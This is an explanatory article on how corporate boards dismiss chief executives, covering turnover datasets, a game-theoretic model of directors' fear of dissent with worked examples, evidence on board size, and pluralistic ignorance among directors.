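# Board factions, director defection and the dismissal of chief executives

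## How a board dismisses a chief executive and how researchers study it

A board of directors is the small group of people who oversee a company on behalf of its owners. Its most important power is to hire and dismiss the chief executive officer (CEO). No single director holds that power, so removing a CEO requires a coalition of enough directors who have agreed, openly or tacitly, to vote the same way. Those directors usually have to find one another while the CEO sits on the same board, and often chairs it. Most research on the subject comes from management and finance scholars who study large American listed companies. They have learned a good deal about when CEOs lose their jobs, but much less about what directors tell each other beforehand.

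### Who sits on a board and how it votes

*A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) covers companies whose boards averaged just over nine members. The S&P 1500 is an index of large, medium and small US companies. An inside director is also an executive or employee of the company. The CEO is nearly always one, and at many large companies the only one. An independent director has no job at the company and no business tie to it that is disqualifying under the listing rules. A few directors are neither, such as one who is also the company's outside lawyer. Since the early 2000s the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq have required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A director who owes the seat to the CEO can still qualify as independent, because the test covers jobs and money.

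Shareholders elect the directors but seldom choose between candidates. The board proposes a slate, and Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) note in *Co-opted Boards* that the CEO at least approves it and shareholders almost always elect it. The exceptions are contests in which a dissident investor runs rival candidates, and companies with a controlling holder, meaning a person or body with enough votes to elect or remove a majority of the directors. Shareholders also generally hold the power to remove directors, so a board can dismiss a CEO but usually cannot remove the CEO from the board. Employment contracts therefore often require a departing CEO to resign the seat as well.

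Company law and each company's charter and bylaws set the voting rules. The usual rules are those of Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated. A majority of the whole board makes a quorum, and a majority of the directors present carries a decision, unless the company's charter or bylaws require more. If all nine members of a board are present, dismissal takes five votes, and an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If only five are present, three votes are enough.

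A CEO who is also a director counts towards the quorum and may vote. Delaware's statute does not bar CEOs from voting on their own removal, though boards commonly discuss it without executives in the room. If the CEO votes against removal, the coalition on a nine-member board needs five of the other eight directors. On a six-member board it needs four of the other five, because a tie leaves the CEO in office. Someone must also call a meeting, because the board can act without one only if every director consents, including the CEO.

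That task often falls to the chair, and in about half of the company-years in Gentry and colleagues' data the CEO was also the chair. These CEOs were about 35% less likely to be dismissed. Some of that gap may exist because successful CEOs are more likely to be given both titles, so it is not a clean measure of how much the chair's powers protect a CEO from dismissal. New CEOs now rarely become chair on appointment. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026), an annual count by an executive search firm, puts the share at 8%.

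### Why dismissals are hard to see

Forced turnover is a departure that the board brought about, as opposed to retirement, illness or a better offer. Researchers usually have to infer it because US companies do not publish how directors voted and have to disclose little about the departure. Within four business days, a listed company must file a notice, Form 8-K, stating that its CEO has left and when, but it need not give a reason. If the CEO also leaves the board over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must describe the disagreement, but only briefly.

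Both the CEO and the company have reasons to keep a dismissal vague. A CEO who "resigns" can keep severance and retirement benefits and some standing in the job market. The company avoids a lawsuit over whether it had contractual "cause" and protects any promise by the CEO not to join a competitor, which an open firing might void. *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025), a study by exechange, a firm that tracks CEO exits, describes one example. In August 2024 Starbucks announced that Laxman Narasimhan was "stepping down" with immediate effect. A filing the next day called his exit a termination without cause, but also denied any disagreement between him and the company. About 31% of the announcements that exechange read between 2017 and 2025 gave no reason for the departure.

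### Sorting forced exits from voluntary ones

The simplest way to identify dismissals is an age cut-off. Coles and colleagues, who call the method approximate, count every departing CEO under 60 as forced out and all others as not. This counts a 52-year-old who leaves for a better job or falls ill as dismissed, and a 63-year-old whom the board has fired as retired. Neither case is unusual. Spencer Stuart found that departing S&P 1500 CEOs in 2025 were 61.8 years old on average, so the cut-off is close to the middle of the distribution. And exechange found that about 30% of CEOs who announced their retirement did so before turning 60.

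Other researchers also check whether the CEO stayed on the board, assuming that companies do not keep people they have fired. Gentry and colleagues found counter-examples when they compared their own coding with three datasets used in earlier published studies. Donald Peterson left as CEO of the telecommunications company Avaya at 57, in the same week that it reported a fall in quarterly profit to $44 million from $194 million a year earlier. He stayed on as chairman for two months, and one dataset recorded his exit as voluntary. Ray Irani was 75 when he gave up the top job at Occidental Petroleum under pressure from large investors. He remained as executive chairman, and a different dataset recorded his exit as voluntary too. An age cut-off would have classified Peterson's exit as a dismissal, but not Irani's.

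Press reports contain more information. The most widely used scheme, published by the finance scholar Robert Parrino in 1997, combines news coverage with the CEO's age and the gap between announcement and departure. It relies on reporters having learned the truth, and it keeps some of the age problem. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, applied the scheme to S&P 1500 companies and found almost no forced exits among CEOs aged 60 or more. Yet CEOs of that age left noticeably more often when their companies were doing badly. Across all ages, the yearly rate of supposedly voluntary exits was 6.8% at companies with the best share-price performance and 13.7% at those with the worst, which suggests that some of these exits were forced.

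Gentry and colleagues read their way through the problem instead. Their coders worked from news stories and regulatory filings on 4,141 departures between 2000 and 2018 and gave each one of eight codes:

- death
- illness
- dismissal for job performance
- dismissal for personal conduct
- retirement
- a new opportunity
- other, such as a merger or the end of an interim appointment
- missing information

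They recorded 870 dismissals for performance and 153 for conduct, together about a quarter of all departures. Each entry lists its sources so that later researchers can dispute it, and the team has since extended the coverage in its *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021). An independent coder who repeated 200 cases agreed on 87% of them. The main error is undercounting dismissals, because the coders assumed an exit was voluntary until they found evidence otherwise. A dismissal that no journalist uncovered is still counted as a retirement. The two dismissal categories can also overlap. The retailer Best Buy removed Brian Dunn in 2012 for breaking its rules on personal conduct, but sales had been falling for months, and the board might have let him stay if they had been better.

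The choice of method affects which exits count as dismissals. Gentry and colleagues compared four datasets and found that they classified 10% to 25% of shared cases differently, and the correlations between them were only 0.43 to 0.62. In all four, dismissal became more likely as share prices fell. More detailed results were less consistent. For example, downgrades by stock analysts predicted dismissal in three of the datasets but had no visible effect in the fourth.

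Systematic classification errors do more harm than random ones. Under the Parrino scheme, the yearly rate of forced exits falls from 4.6% in a CEO's second year to 1.0% after year 17, which scholars had taken as a sign that CEOs become entrenched. Jenter and Lewellen attribute much of the decline to the scheme itself, because long-serving CEOs are older and the scheme tends to classify older CEOs' departures as retirements. The same bias could exaggerate the effect of anything that builds up over a CEO's tenure and is thought to protect the CEO, including a board filled with the CEO's own appointees.

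### Performance and the rate of dismissal

Most of this research is about whether boards remove CEOs whose companies do badly. The standard measure is turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much the chance of dismissal rises when a company does badly. Suppose researchers rank 1,000 companies by share-price return and compare the worst 100 with the best 100. If seven of the worst and one of the best dismiss their CEO within the year, the gap is six percentage points. If the counts are five and three, the gap is only two points, although the same number of CEOs have lost their jobs. A high rate of dismissal can therefore go with low sensitivity. According to Jenter and Lewellen's summary, earlier studies put the actual gap between the bottom and top tenths at two to six points.

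A share price also moves for reasons outside the CEO's control, so researchers normally subtract the industry's return from the company's. Boards don't seem to adjust fully for these outside factors. Jenter and Kanaan, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, examined 875 forced exits between 1993 and 2009 and found that CEOs were significantly more likely to be fired after a bad shock to their whole peer group.

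Jenter and Lewellen's own proposal is to stop sorting exits altogether. They assume that departures at the very best-performing companies have nothing to do with bad performance, and use that rate as a baseline for everyone. The rate of "performance-induced" turnover at some performance level *x* is then

P(induced at *x*) = [P(any exit at *x*) − P(baseline)] / [1 − P(baseline)]

where the denominator allows for CEOs who would have left that year anyway. In their data 18.73% of CEOs left in a year in the bottom tenth of performance and 7.69% in the top tenth, so the induced rate at the bottom is (0.1873 − 0.0769) / (1 − 0.0769), or about 12%. Averaged over all companies it is 4.4% a year. Set against a total exit rate of 11.7%, that makes 38% of all departures due to performance. A second model, which allows for some performance-induced exits even at the top, raises the share to 55%.

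These figures suggest that boards are less passive than the count of open firings implies. However, they do not measure firings, because they include CEOs who resign over bad results, whether or not any director acted, and exclude CEOs whom the board removes over a scandal.

Counting the CEOs who leave for any reason is a first step in measuring the current level of dismissals. The search firm Spencer Stuart counted 168 new CEOs in the S&P 1500 in 2025, the most since 2010, including 59 in the S&P 500, the index of the largest companies. The count varies by source. Spencer Stuart's figure for S&P 500 appointments rose 11%, from 53 in 2024. *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*, from the rival search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, shows almost no change in S&P 500 departures, with 58 in 2024 and 59 in 2025.

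Estimates differ even more on how many of those exits were forced. By exechange's scoring, 39.8% of 2025 CEO departures from companies in the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest listed in the US, were forced. That share was 18.7% in 2017 and peaked at 41.6% in 2024. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) reports that 11% of Russell 3000 companies announced a new CEO in 2025. Multiplying the two 2025 figures gives a forced exit at roughly 4.4% of companies, or about one in 23.

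| Measure | Companies and years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forced exits under the Parrino scheme (Jenter and Lewellen) | S&P 1500, 1993–2010 | 2.8% |
| Dismissals coded by hand (Gentry and colleagues) | S&P 1500, 2000–2018 | about 3.6%, taking 1,500 companies a year |
| Exits scored as forced (exechange) | Russell 3000, 2025 | about 4.4% |
| Performance-induced exits (Jenter and Lewellen) | S&P 1500, 1993–2011 | 4.4% to 6.4% |

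The first three rows are weak evidence of a rising trend, because the method changes along with the years. exechange scores each departure on nine warning signs, including short notice, short tenure, an unexplained exit and a weak share price, and treats a score of eight or more out of ten as forced. The score is a poor tool for measuring turnover-performance sensitivity, because a weak share price itself makes a departure more likely to be classed as forced. The accounting firm PwC, which was stricter, judged that four of the 56 S&P 500 CEOs who left in 2022, or 7%, had resigned under pressure, while exechange's figure for its broader index that year was 32.4%.

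The link to performance may also have weakened recently. Harvard Business Review reported that 18% of S&P 500 companies in the bottom quarter for shareholder returns changed CEO in 2024, against 7% of the rest. In 2025 the figures were 14% and 12%. This change covers only one year, and the figures include retirements as well as dismissals. Misconduct played a part in only 1.6% of the exits that exechange studied, but it is a growing cause, according to Ewen's *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024* (November 2026).

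### Looking inside the boardroom

Berns, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Chief Executive Officer Dismissal*, reviewed research from several disciplines and divided it into antecedents, outcomes and moderators. Antecedents, such as falling returns or an accounting scandal, lead to a dismissal. Outcomes, such as the stock market's reaction or the successor's results, follow it. Moderators strengthen or weaken these links, as when a CEO who also chairs the board survives results that would have led to another CEO's dismissal. Researchers study antecedents most. Of 27 dismissal studies that Gentry and colleagues found in two leading management journals, 15 examined why dismissals happen.

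Most of this work takes the company as the unit of study and treats the board as a single actor that either fires the chief executive or does not. The data don't distinguish a 9–0 vote from a 5–4 vote, and they omit attempts that failed by one vote. To study coalitions, researchers need records of individual directors, which exist in only a few places.

China has the fullest public record of directors' dissent. Since 2004 its securities regulator has required listed companies to disclose votes in which an independent director dissented, with the director's name, the proposal and the director's stated opinion. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2013), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected 652 such proposals from 2004 to 2009. Only about 6.6% of independent directors openly dissented at all in those six years, and in 431 of the 652 cases just one director did. The records let researchers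 compare directors who faced the same proposal on the same board, which no American source allows. But management sponsors most of the proposals, and the state or another dominant shareholder often controls the company, so a lone vote against a management proposal there is quite different from a plot to remove an American CEO.

Board minutes give more detail than public sources but are much harder to get. Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach obtained private minutes from Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake, and published their analysis in 2013. The minutes documented forced exits that could not have been identified from public information, which is direct evidence that every method based on press reports misses some. However, minutes are a formal record and don't show a coalition that formed by telephone the night before a meeting.

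Researchers have to ask the directors about those conversations. Stewart Friedman and Harbir Singh used a survey in the 1980s to learn which successions the board had initiated, and Myles Mace based *Directors: Myth and Reality* (1971) on interviews with directors and executives. Surveys and interviews can reveal private doubts and abandoned plans, which no filing contains, but they depend on busy people agreeing to take part and on directors fairly describing how much courage they showed.

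## Why directors who want a chief executive gone may still vote to keep them

A director who wants the chief executive gone has to judge both whether the CEO is bad for the company and whether enough colleagues will vote for dismissal. A director who is sure of the first but not the second may still vote to keep the CEO, because a CEO who survives the vote can retaliate. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu modelled this problem mathematically in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (2012; later version published in *Management Science*, 2018). They show that a board can keep a CEO whom most of its members privately think is bad, even though all of them would gain from a better one.

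### The cost of dissent

In the model, the CEO is either good or bad, and nobody on the board knows which. Each director receives a private signal, which represents what they have learned from meetings, accounts and conversations. The signals are independent and right more often than not. The directors discuss the CEO and then decide by simple majority vote. If the CEO loses, the board hires a replacement from a pool that also contains good and bad candidates. Eventually everyone learns whether the person in the job is good.

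Directors own shares, so each suffers a loss, G, if the CEO turns out to be bad. G can also include damage to the director's reputation. A director who votes to dismiss a CEO who then survives also suffers a penalty for dissent, C. The CEO may leave that director off the slate at the next election, or other boards may hear that the director is a troublemaker and choose someone else. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu cite a 1997 *Wall Street Journal* report about a longtime director of the retailer Tandy who quit the board, claiming to have been punished for criticizing the CEO. Dissenters avoid this penalty if the CEO is dismissed, since the CEO is no longer there to punish them.

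Suppose first that C is zero. Every director then votes according to their own signal, so the majority vote pools what they all know, and larger boards make better decisions. If each signal is right 70% of the time and good and bad CEOs are equally common, a majority of three directors is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine is right 90%.

Once C is large enough relative to G, every director speaks well of the CEO and votes to keep them, whatever their own signal. Even if all nine directors on a board had bad signals, the CEO would win by nine votes to nil. A director may think it quite likely that colleagues have doubts and still decide that finding out is too risky. The vote can therefore happen without pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group share a doubt but each believes the others do not.

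### A worked example

A stripped-down version makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The figures are illustrative and do not come from Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu. Take a director who is certain that the CEO is bad and that a replacement would be good, and who has to vote without any discussion beforehand. Dismissal needs *k* votes. There are three possibilities:

- If *k* or more of the others vote to dismiss, the CEO goes anyway and this director's vote changes nothing.
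- If exactly *k* − 1 of the others do, this director's vote removes the CEO and avoids the loss G.
- If fewer than *k* − 1 do, the motion fails whatever this director does, and a vote for it costs C.

Voting to dismiss is therefore worthwhile if

C/G < P(exactly *k* − 1 others vote to dismiss) / P(fewer than *k* − 1 do)

The right-hand side is the highest ratio of C to G at which the director will still vote to dismiss.

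If the CEO sits on a board of five and votes to stay, dismissal needs three of the other four votes. Our director's vote therefore decides the outcome only when exactly two of the other three colleagues vote to dismiss. If each of them does so independently with probability *q* = 0.6, the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance that fewer than two do is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.352. Dividing the first by the second gives a limit of 1.23, so the director will vote to dismiss as long as a failed vote harms them less than 1.23 times as much as keeping a bad CEO.

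A board of four also needs three votes, but the director has only two colleagues. Both must vote to dismiss, which happens with probability 0.36, so the limit is 0.36/0.64, or 0.56. The risk of a failed vote is now enough to deter the director from voting to dismiss, even if failure would do them only a little over half as much harm as a bad CEO.

| Board size, including the CEO | Votes needed from the other directors | Limit on C/G if *q* = 0.6 | Limit on C/G if *q* = 0.8 |
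|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 3 of 4 | 1.23 | 3.69 |
| 6 | 4 of 5 | 0.66 | 2.27 |
| 7 | 4 of 6 | 1.09 | 3.54 |
| 8 | 5 of 7 | 0.68 | 2.49 |
| 9 | 5 of 8 | 1.00 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 6 of 9 | 0.69 | 2.61 |

Whether the board has an odd or even number of seats matters more here than its size. On an even board, a tie keeps the CEO in office, so the CEO's own vote means the opposition needs one more supporter. Adding a fifth director to a board of four leaves the number of votes needed for dismissal at three and adds someone who might cast one. Adding a sixth raises the number needed to four. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu treat a CEO who votes as making the board one member smaller. This understates the effect, because dismissal still requires a majority of the full board. The understatement is largest on very small boards, including those of some AI labs, and shrinks as boards grow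 and one vote counts for less.

The limit also depends on whether the CEO is in the room, because the usual Delaware rule counts only the directors present. If the CEO leaves a meeting of a four-member board, the motion needs two votes of three instead of three of four, and at a *q* of 0.6 the limit rises from 0.56 to 3.0. On a five-member board the CEO's absence changes nothing, because a majority of the remaining four is still three.

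The limit depends heavily on what directors expect of each other, as the last column shows. When *q* rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the limit roughly triples or more on every board in the table. Even the four-member board, the worst placed, has a higher limit at 0.8 than any board has at 0.6. But *q* is only a director's guess about colleagues who are making the same guess. If C/G is above the limit, our director keeps quiet, and so do colleagues who reason the same way. Each then has to lower *q*, which lowers the limit and leads more directors to keep quiet. If *q* falls to zero, the limit does too, and nobody will vote to dismiss if C is above zero.

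These limits are too high for real directors, who are not certain that the CEO is bad. If a director's signal is right 70% of the time and half of all candidates are bad, the CEO is 70% likely to be bad and a replacement 50% likely. Dismissal then reduces the chance of having a bad CEO by only 20 percentage points, so the expected gain from a decisive vote is a fifth of G. On the five-member board, that would cut the limit from 1.23 to about 0.25.

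### What changes when directors can talk first

In both versions of *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, directors discuss the CEO before they vote. This lets doubters count their supporters and call a vote only if they are sure to win. If everyone speaks honestly, they all know how many doubters there are and vote the same way, so no vote fails. But voicing doubts in the discussion is still risky, because the CEO may hear about it.

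In the working paper the directors all report their signals at the same moment, truthfully or not. If the CEO survives, there is a chance, *r*, that the CEO learns who reported a bad one, and each of those directors then pays C. Honest discussion is possible only if

*r*C/G ≤ *M* × *D* / (1 − *M*)

Here *M* is the chance, as judged by a director with a bad signal, that a majority of directors have bad signals. *D* is the CEO's chance of being bad minus a replacement's. With five directors besides the CEO, signals that are right 70% of the time, and equal numbers of good and bad candidates, *M* is 0.746 and *D* is 0.2, so the limit is 0.59.

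Directors are therefore much more willing to speak honestly when their reports are confidential. If the CEO is certain to hear what each director reported, directors speak honestly only when C is below 0.59 times G. If the chance of a leak is one in four, they speak honestly until C reaches about 2.35 times G. If there is no risk of a leak, no director has a reason to lie. A secret ballot offers only limited protection. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu point out that a CEO who can't find out who dissented may try to replace the whole board.

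Discussion in the model is easier than most boards could arrange, because everyone speaks at once. Nobody has to go first, and nobody can wait to see how others react to a colleague's remark before making a similar one.

Warther's earlier paper, *Board effectiveness and board dissent* (1998), models a two-member board in which the CEO can eject a hostile director. According to Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's summary, the directors become reluctant to oppose management and often vote unanimously in its favour. In both models directors fear retaliation, which implies that an outsider can learn little from a unanimous vote. But Warther's model has only two directors, so it cannot show how the problem changes as the board grows, or what happens when some directors know more than others.

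The many lone dissenters whom Jiang and colleagues found in China do not fit either model very well. In both models, a director who dissents alone incurs C without changing the outcome, so the Chinese directors must have had some motive other than winning the vote.

A board can also fail to remove a CEO for reasons other than fear. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2019) models decisions made over time and shows that a board can keep a policy that every director agrees is worse than an available alternative. An outsider who sees a weak CEO stay on therefore can't conclude that the directors were afraid.

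If fear is the cause, the remedies are to lower C or raise G. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu suggest guaranteeing directors their seats for some period, keeping the CEO out of director nominations, and paying directors more in shares. They accept that a shareholding large enough to outweigh the cost of dissent might be very expensive for the company, or leave the director with too much money in one stock.

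Their model also assumes that directors lose nothing when they succeed in removing a CEO, which may be wrong. *Sacking a CEO can 'harm a board director's career'* (Hinks, 2025) reports research finding that directors who take drastic action against underperforming leaders damage their own reputations. If that loss falls on the whole board, it must be subtracted from the gain from removing a bad CEO, which lowers the limit on C/G.

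### Insiders, good news and delay

Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu extend the model in three directions, the first of which is to distinguish inside directors from outsiders. In the model, insiders receive more reliable signals because they work with the CEO every day, but they also have more to lose by dissenting because their careers are tied to the CEO's. If insiders would speak honestly among themselves, the best board consists only of insiders. If they would not, replacing some of them with outsiders can help in two ways. The outsiders have less to fear, and the remaining insiders grow bolder because they expect the outsiders to speak up. The best board then has as many insiders as it can without anyone falling silent. The board should exclude insiders entirely only if they would never speak honestly.

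This contradicts the common view that more outsiders are always better, but it leaves out the possibility that an insider who wants the CEO's job could be bolder. The evidence on dismissal that Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu cite supports the part about fear. Michael Weisbach found in 1988 that boards with more outsiders were more likely to replace a CEO who was doing badly.

The second extension adds public information, such as the company's latest profits. This information is imperfect, but everyone can see it. Bad news helps directors coordinate, because it gives a director with doubts more reason to think that the CEO is bad and that others agree. Good news has the opposite effect, and can silence directors who would otherwise have been honest.

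Suppose the five directors whose limit was 0.59 also see public news that is right 60% of the time. The limit rises to 1.05 after bad news and falls to 0.25 after good news. If *r*C/G is 0.4 on this board, then with no news the directors would discuss the CEO honestly, and they would dismiss the CEO if three of the five had bad signals. After one good set of results, they would all praise the CEO instead. More disclosure may therefore fail to embolden a board, because a good quarter can protect a CEO whose long-term strategy most of the directors think is wrong.

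The third extension adds timing by giving the board two votes. Between the votes, directors see public news, such as a collapse in the share price, that is so revealing that they should follow it and ignore their own signals. Waiting for this news makes it much safer to vote against the CEO. However, if the news is bad, each director has already lost G, and will lose it again if the replacement also turns out to be bad. Above a certain ratio of *r*C to G, the board never dismisses the CEO at the first vote, because directors would rather take the bigger loss on their shares than risk being caught in a minority.

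Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu use this to explain why boards so often act late. One of their examples is General Motors, whose board removed Robert Stempel in 1992, after the company reported $6.5 billion in losses over the previous two years. They also cite a 2011 study by Ertugrul and Krishnan of boards that dismissed the CEO before any large fall in the share price. Directors on those boards owned more shares and took more of their pay in equity, as the model predicts. But those companies were also better governed in other ways, so the directors' shareholdings may not be why the boards acted early.

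The same reasoning might help explain Jenter and Kanaan's finding that boards fire more CEOs after a shock to the whole industry. Directors learn little about their own CEO from such a shock, but it could still lead each of them to believe that the others are ready to act.

### Whether small boards act more readily

Scholars and investors often recommend small boards because they think small boards can confront a CEO more easily. They argue that members of a large board leave the unpleasant work to others and find it harder to agree. The economist Michael Jensen wrote in 1993 that boards of more than seven or eight people are "less likely to function effectively and are easier for the CEO to control" (quoted in Bennedsen, Kongsted and Nielsen, 2006, *The Causal Effect of Board Size*).

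Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu argue that whether a larger board is better depends on how much each director knows. More directors bring more information, but they also raise the number who must agree. If their private signals are poor, the difficulty of getting agreement eventually outweighs the added information, so there is a best board size. If each signal is more likely to be right than a candidate from the pool is to be good, the paper concludes that a larger board makes it easier for directors to be honest and is always better.

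That last claim does not always hold under the working paper's formula. The five directors in the earlier example easily pass the test, with signals that are right 70% of the time and a pool in which 50% of candidates are good. Yet the limit on *r*C/G falls from 0.75 for three directors to 0.59 for five and 0.53 for seven. A bigger board of well-informed directors makes better decisions if everyone is honest, but getting them to be honest can still become harder.

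The empirical case for small boards begins with David Yermack's 1996 study of 452 large US companies between 1984 and 1991. According to Bennedsen and colleagues, it mainly found that companies with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q (roughly, market value divided by the book value of assets) and fired their CEOs more often. Yermack later told the *Wall Street Journal* (quoted in NYU Stern's *Prof. David Yermack on the connection between a company's success*, 2014) that small boards are more likely to dismiss a CEO for poor performance, and that this threat declines significantly as boards grow.

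Even the "small" boards in his sample were not very small. Boards mostly had six to 24 members, and few had fewer than six. Eisenberg, Sundgren and Wells (1998) note in *Larger Board Size and Decreasing Firm Value in Small Firms* that he found no consistent link between size and value below six members. Most of the fall in value came between five and ten members, and there was almost none between ten and 18.

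A correlation of this kind also has several possible causes. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, accept that companies with smaller boards tend to decide differently about replacing CEOs, but warn that something else may determine both board size and company results. If so, shrinking the board would not improve results. A company might also add directors because it is in trouble. The same objection applies to dismissal, since owners who are impatient with weak managers might well choose a small board too.

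Two Nordic studies looked at much smaller boards. Eisenberg and colleagues examined 879 Finnish companies, most of them private, with a median board of three and median assets of about $800,000. Companies with bigger boards had lower returns on assets, which is profit as a share of what the company owns. Bennedsen and colleagues argued that this was because companies belonging to a larger business group tend to have both bigger boards and lower returns.

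Their own study of 6,850 private Danish companies used the number of children the CEO had to estimate how board size affects profits. CEOs with more adult children had bigger boards, because relatives often took seats, and the researchers argued that family size should not otherwise affect profits. They found no effect on returns among boards of three to five members and a small negative effect among boards of six or more. Neither study measured dismissals. More than three-quarters of the Danish CEOs were also owners, so it is hard to learn anything from these companies about directors who fear a hired manager.

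The best evidence that board size itself does harm comes from Germany, where a supervisory board appoints and oversees the management board, which includes the CEO and runs the company. In *Does Board Size Matter?*, Jenter, Schmid and Urban (2023) used a 1976 law that sets a minimum size for supervisory boards. The minimum is 12 members for companies with between 2,000 and 10,000 employees in Germany, and 16 for companies with more than 10,000. Companies just above and just below 10,000 employees should be much alike except for the size of their boards, so a sudden drop in performance at that threshold is probably due to the extra directors.

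Jenter and colleagues compared 67 companies with 7,500 to 12,500 domestic employees from 1987 to 2016, and checked the results on 104 companies in a wider size range. At the legal threshold, the median board grew from 12 to 16 members. Return on assets fell by 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and Tobin's Q fell by 0.17 to 0.23 from an average of 1.35. They found no significant drop at eight other thresholds where the law changes nothing.

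Companies might have held back hiring to avoid the bigger board, although there was no sign of this in the data. So the researchers also studied the introduction of the law, when companies had little time to adjust. They compared 38 companies that had more than 10,000 employees with 38 that had fewer, before and after the change. Return on assets at the larger companies fell by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points relative to the smaller ones. Both designs, which cover different decades, show that forcing a company to have a large board makes it less profitable.

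Jenter and colleagues ran four tests of whether companies above the line changed CEO less often, and found no clear effect. Two estimates were slightly positive and two slightly negative, all within two percentage points of zero. Board size could still affect dismissal, because the margin of error is wide. In the larger sample of 498 company-years, it runs from roughly nine percentage points fewer CEO changes a year to 12 more, a range that includes effects big enough to matter to any CEO. The tests also count every change of CEO, including retirements.

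Yermack's claim is more directly about how strongly CEO turnover depends on performance, and the results on this are also inconclusive. In the narrower band, a company below the line was about 1.1 percentage points more likely to change CEO for each point lower its return on assets was, compared with about 0.2 points for a company above the line. This is what one would expect if large boards tolerate poor results, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the estimates leaned the other way when the researchers used the change in returns instead of their level. They found clearer evidence that companies with large boards had lower profit margins and that investors reacted worse to their acquisitions.

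Germany is also a poor test of the coordination model. The CEO has no vote on the supervisory board. Employees elect half of the board's members, and those members presumably have less to fear from the CEO, who cannot keep them off a slate. The chair has a second vote to break ties, which removes the disadvantage of an even number of directors. The comparison is between boards of 12 and 16, whereas the odds in the worked example shift most between four and seven directors. None of these studies isolates the effect of an extra seat on CEO dismissal for boards of four to seven.

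## How directors find allies on a board

On a real board, unlike in Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, someone has to be the first to voice doubts about the CEO, usually to a single colleague whose reaction is hard to predict. Directors also see little of one another. According to Lorsch (2009), in *Leadership*, a typical American board holds six regular meetings a year, each lasting a late afternoon and most of the next day. Lorsch cites research by Katharina Pick, who found that more than two-thirds of the exchanges in the board meetings she observed were between directors and managers rather than among directors.

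### Doubts that nobody voices

Directors who share a doubt may each believe they are alone in it, which is called pluralistic ignorance. Westphal and Bednar (2005), in *Pluralistic ignorance in corporate boards and firms' strategic persistence*, looked for it by surveying outside directors (those who are not company executives) at more than 200 medium-sized US companies.

Researchers usually detect pluralistic ignorance by comparing what people think with what their colleagues believe they think. Suppose six of a board's nine directors seriously doubt the company's strategy, but the directors guess, on average, that only about two do. The doubters may guess three and the others one, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. The doubters are less mistaken than the others, but they still believe they are in a minority.

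Westphal and Bednar found that when companies were doing badly, outside directors tended to underestimate how far their colleagues shared their concerns. This made them less likely to raise those concerns in meetings, and their boards were less likely to change strategy. The same mistake could protect a CEO, since a director who expects little support has more reason to fear losing a vote to dismiss the CEO.

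Directors judged each other more accurately when more of them were friends and when they had more in common in gender, education, professional background and industry. Benoît Monin, a Stanford psychologist who commented on the study for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, found this surprising because people usually blame a board's silence on its being too close-knit. Monin and the researchers agreed that social ties can either encourage doubts or suppress them, and that nobody had worked out when each happens. This may depend on whether the CEO is part of the circle, since directors who are close to each other but not to the CEO can compare doubts at less risk.

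The survey questions were about strategy rather than the CEO. A director can want the company to sell a division without wanting a new chief executive, and it is more dangerous to criticize the chief executive than the strategy. The survey also relies on directors' own accounts. If directors of a struggling company exaggerate how worried they were, each will seem to have underestimated the others' concern.

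Directors sometimes stay silent for reasons other than misjudging their colleagues' views. FM magazine's *What to do if your board is too friendly* (2019) reports a survey in which 43% of US directors found it difficult to express a dissenting view. *Behind Closed Doors*, a field study of 113 directors on 17 Dutch boards, describes silence as a routine with underlying logics of compliance, risk and impact. A director who keeps quiet because speaking is risky may know exactly what the others think. Boivie, Withers and colleagues interviewed 50 directors and executives of listed US companies and found that directors see themselves mainly as the CEO's partners, not as watchdogs. Directors who see their job this way may be slow to form doubts.

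These causes call for different remedies. Westphal suggested teaching directors about pluralistic ignorance, appointing a devil's advocate, or having everyone write anonymous notes on a strategy's pros and cons for the leader to read out. Anonymous notes also reduce the risk of speaking up, although on a board of four or five the others could probably guess who wrote what.

### From private soundings to a majority

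For *Pawns or Potentates* (1989), Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver asked a large sample of American directors about their work. Lorsch later explained in *America's Changing Corporate Boardrooms* (2013) that a board's most practical source of power was its solidarity, because even a stubborn CEO was unlikely to resist a united board for long. But directors thought it improper to criticize the CEO in a board meeting or to hold discussions without the CEO, so they had no accepted way to find out whether they agreed. CEOs also chaired almost all boards, so they controlled the agenda and could decide who spoke and for how long.

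During the 1990s many boards began to hold executive sessions, which are meetings without the CEO or other managers. Lorsch writes that once directors saw the value of these sessions, they also became comfortable talking informally between meetings. Many boards also gave the independent directors their own leader, either a separate chair or a "lead director". Stock-exchange rules later required most listed companies to hold regular executive sessions. Regular sessions help directors who doubt the CEO because nobody has to alert the CEO by asking for one.

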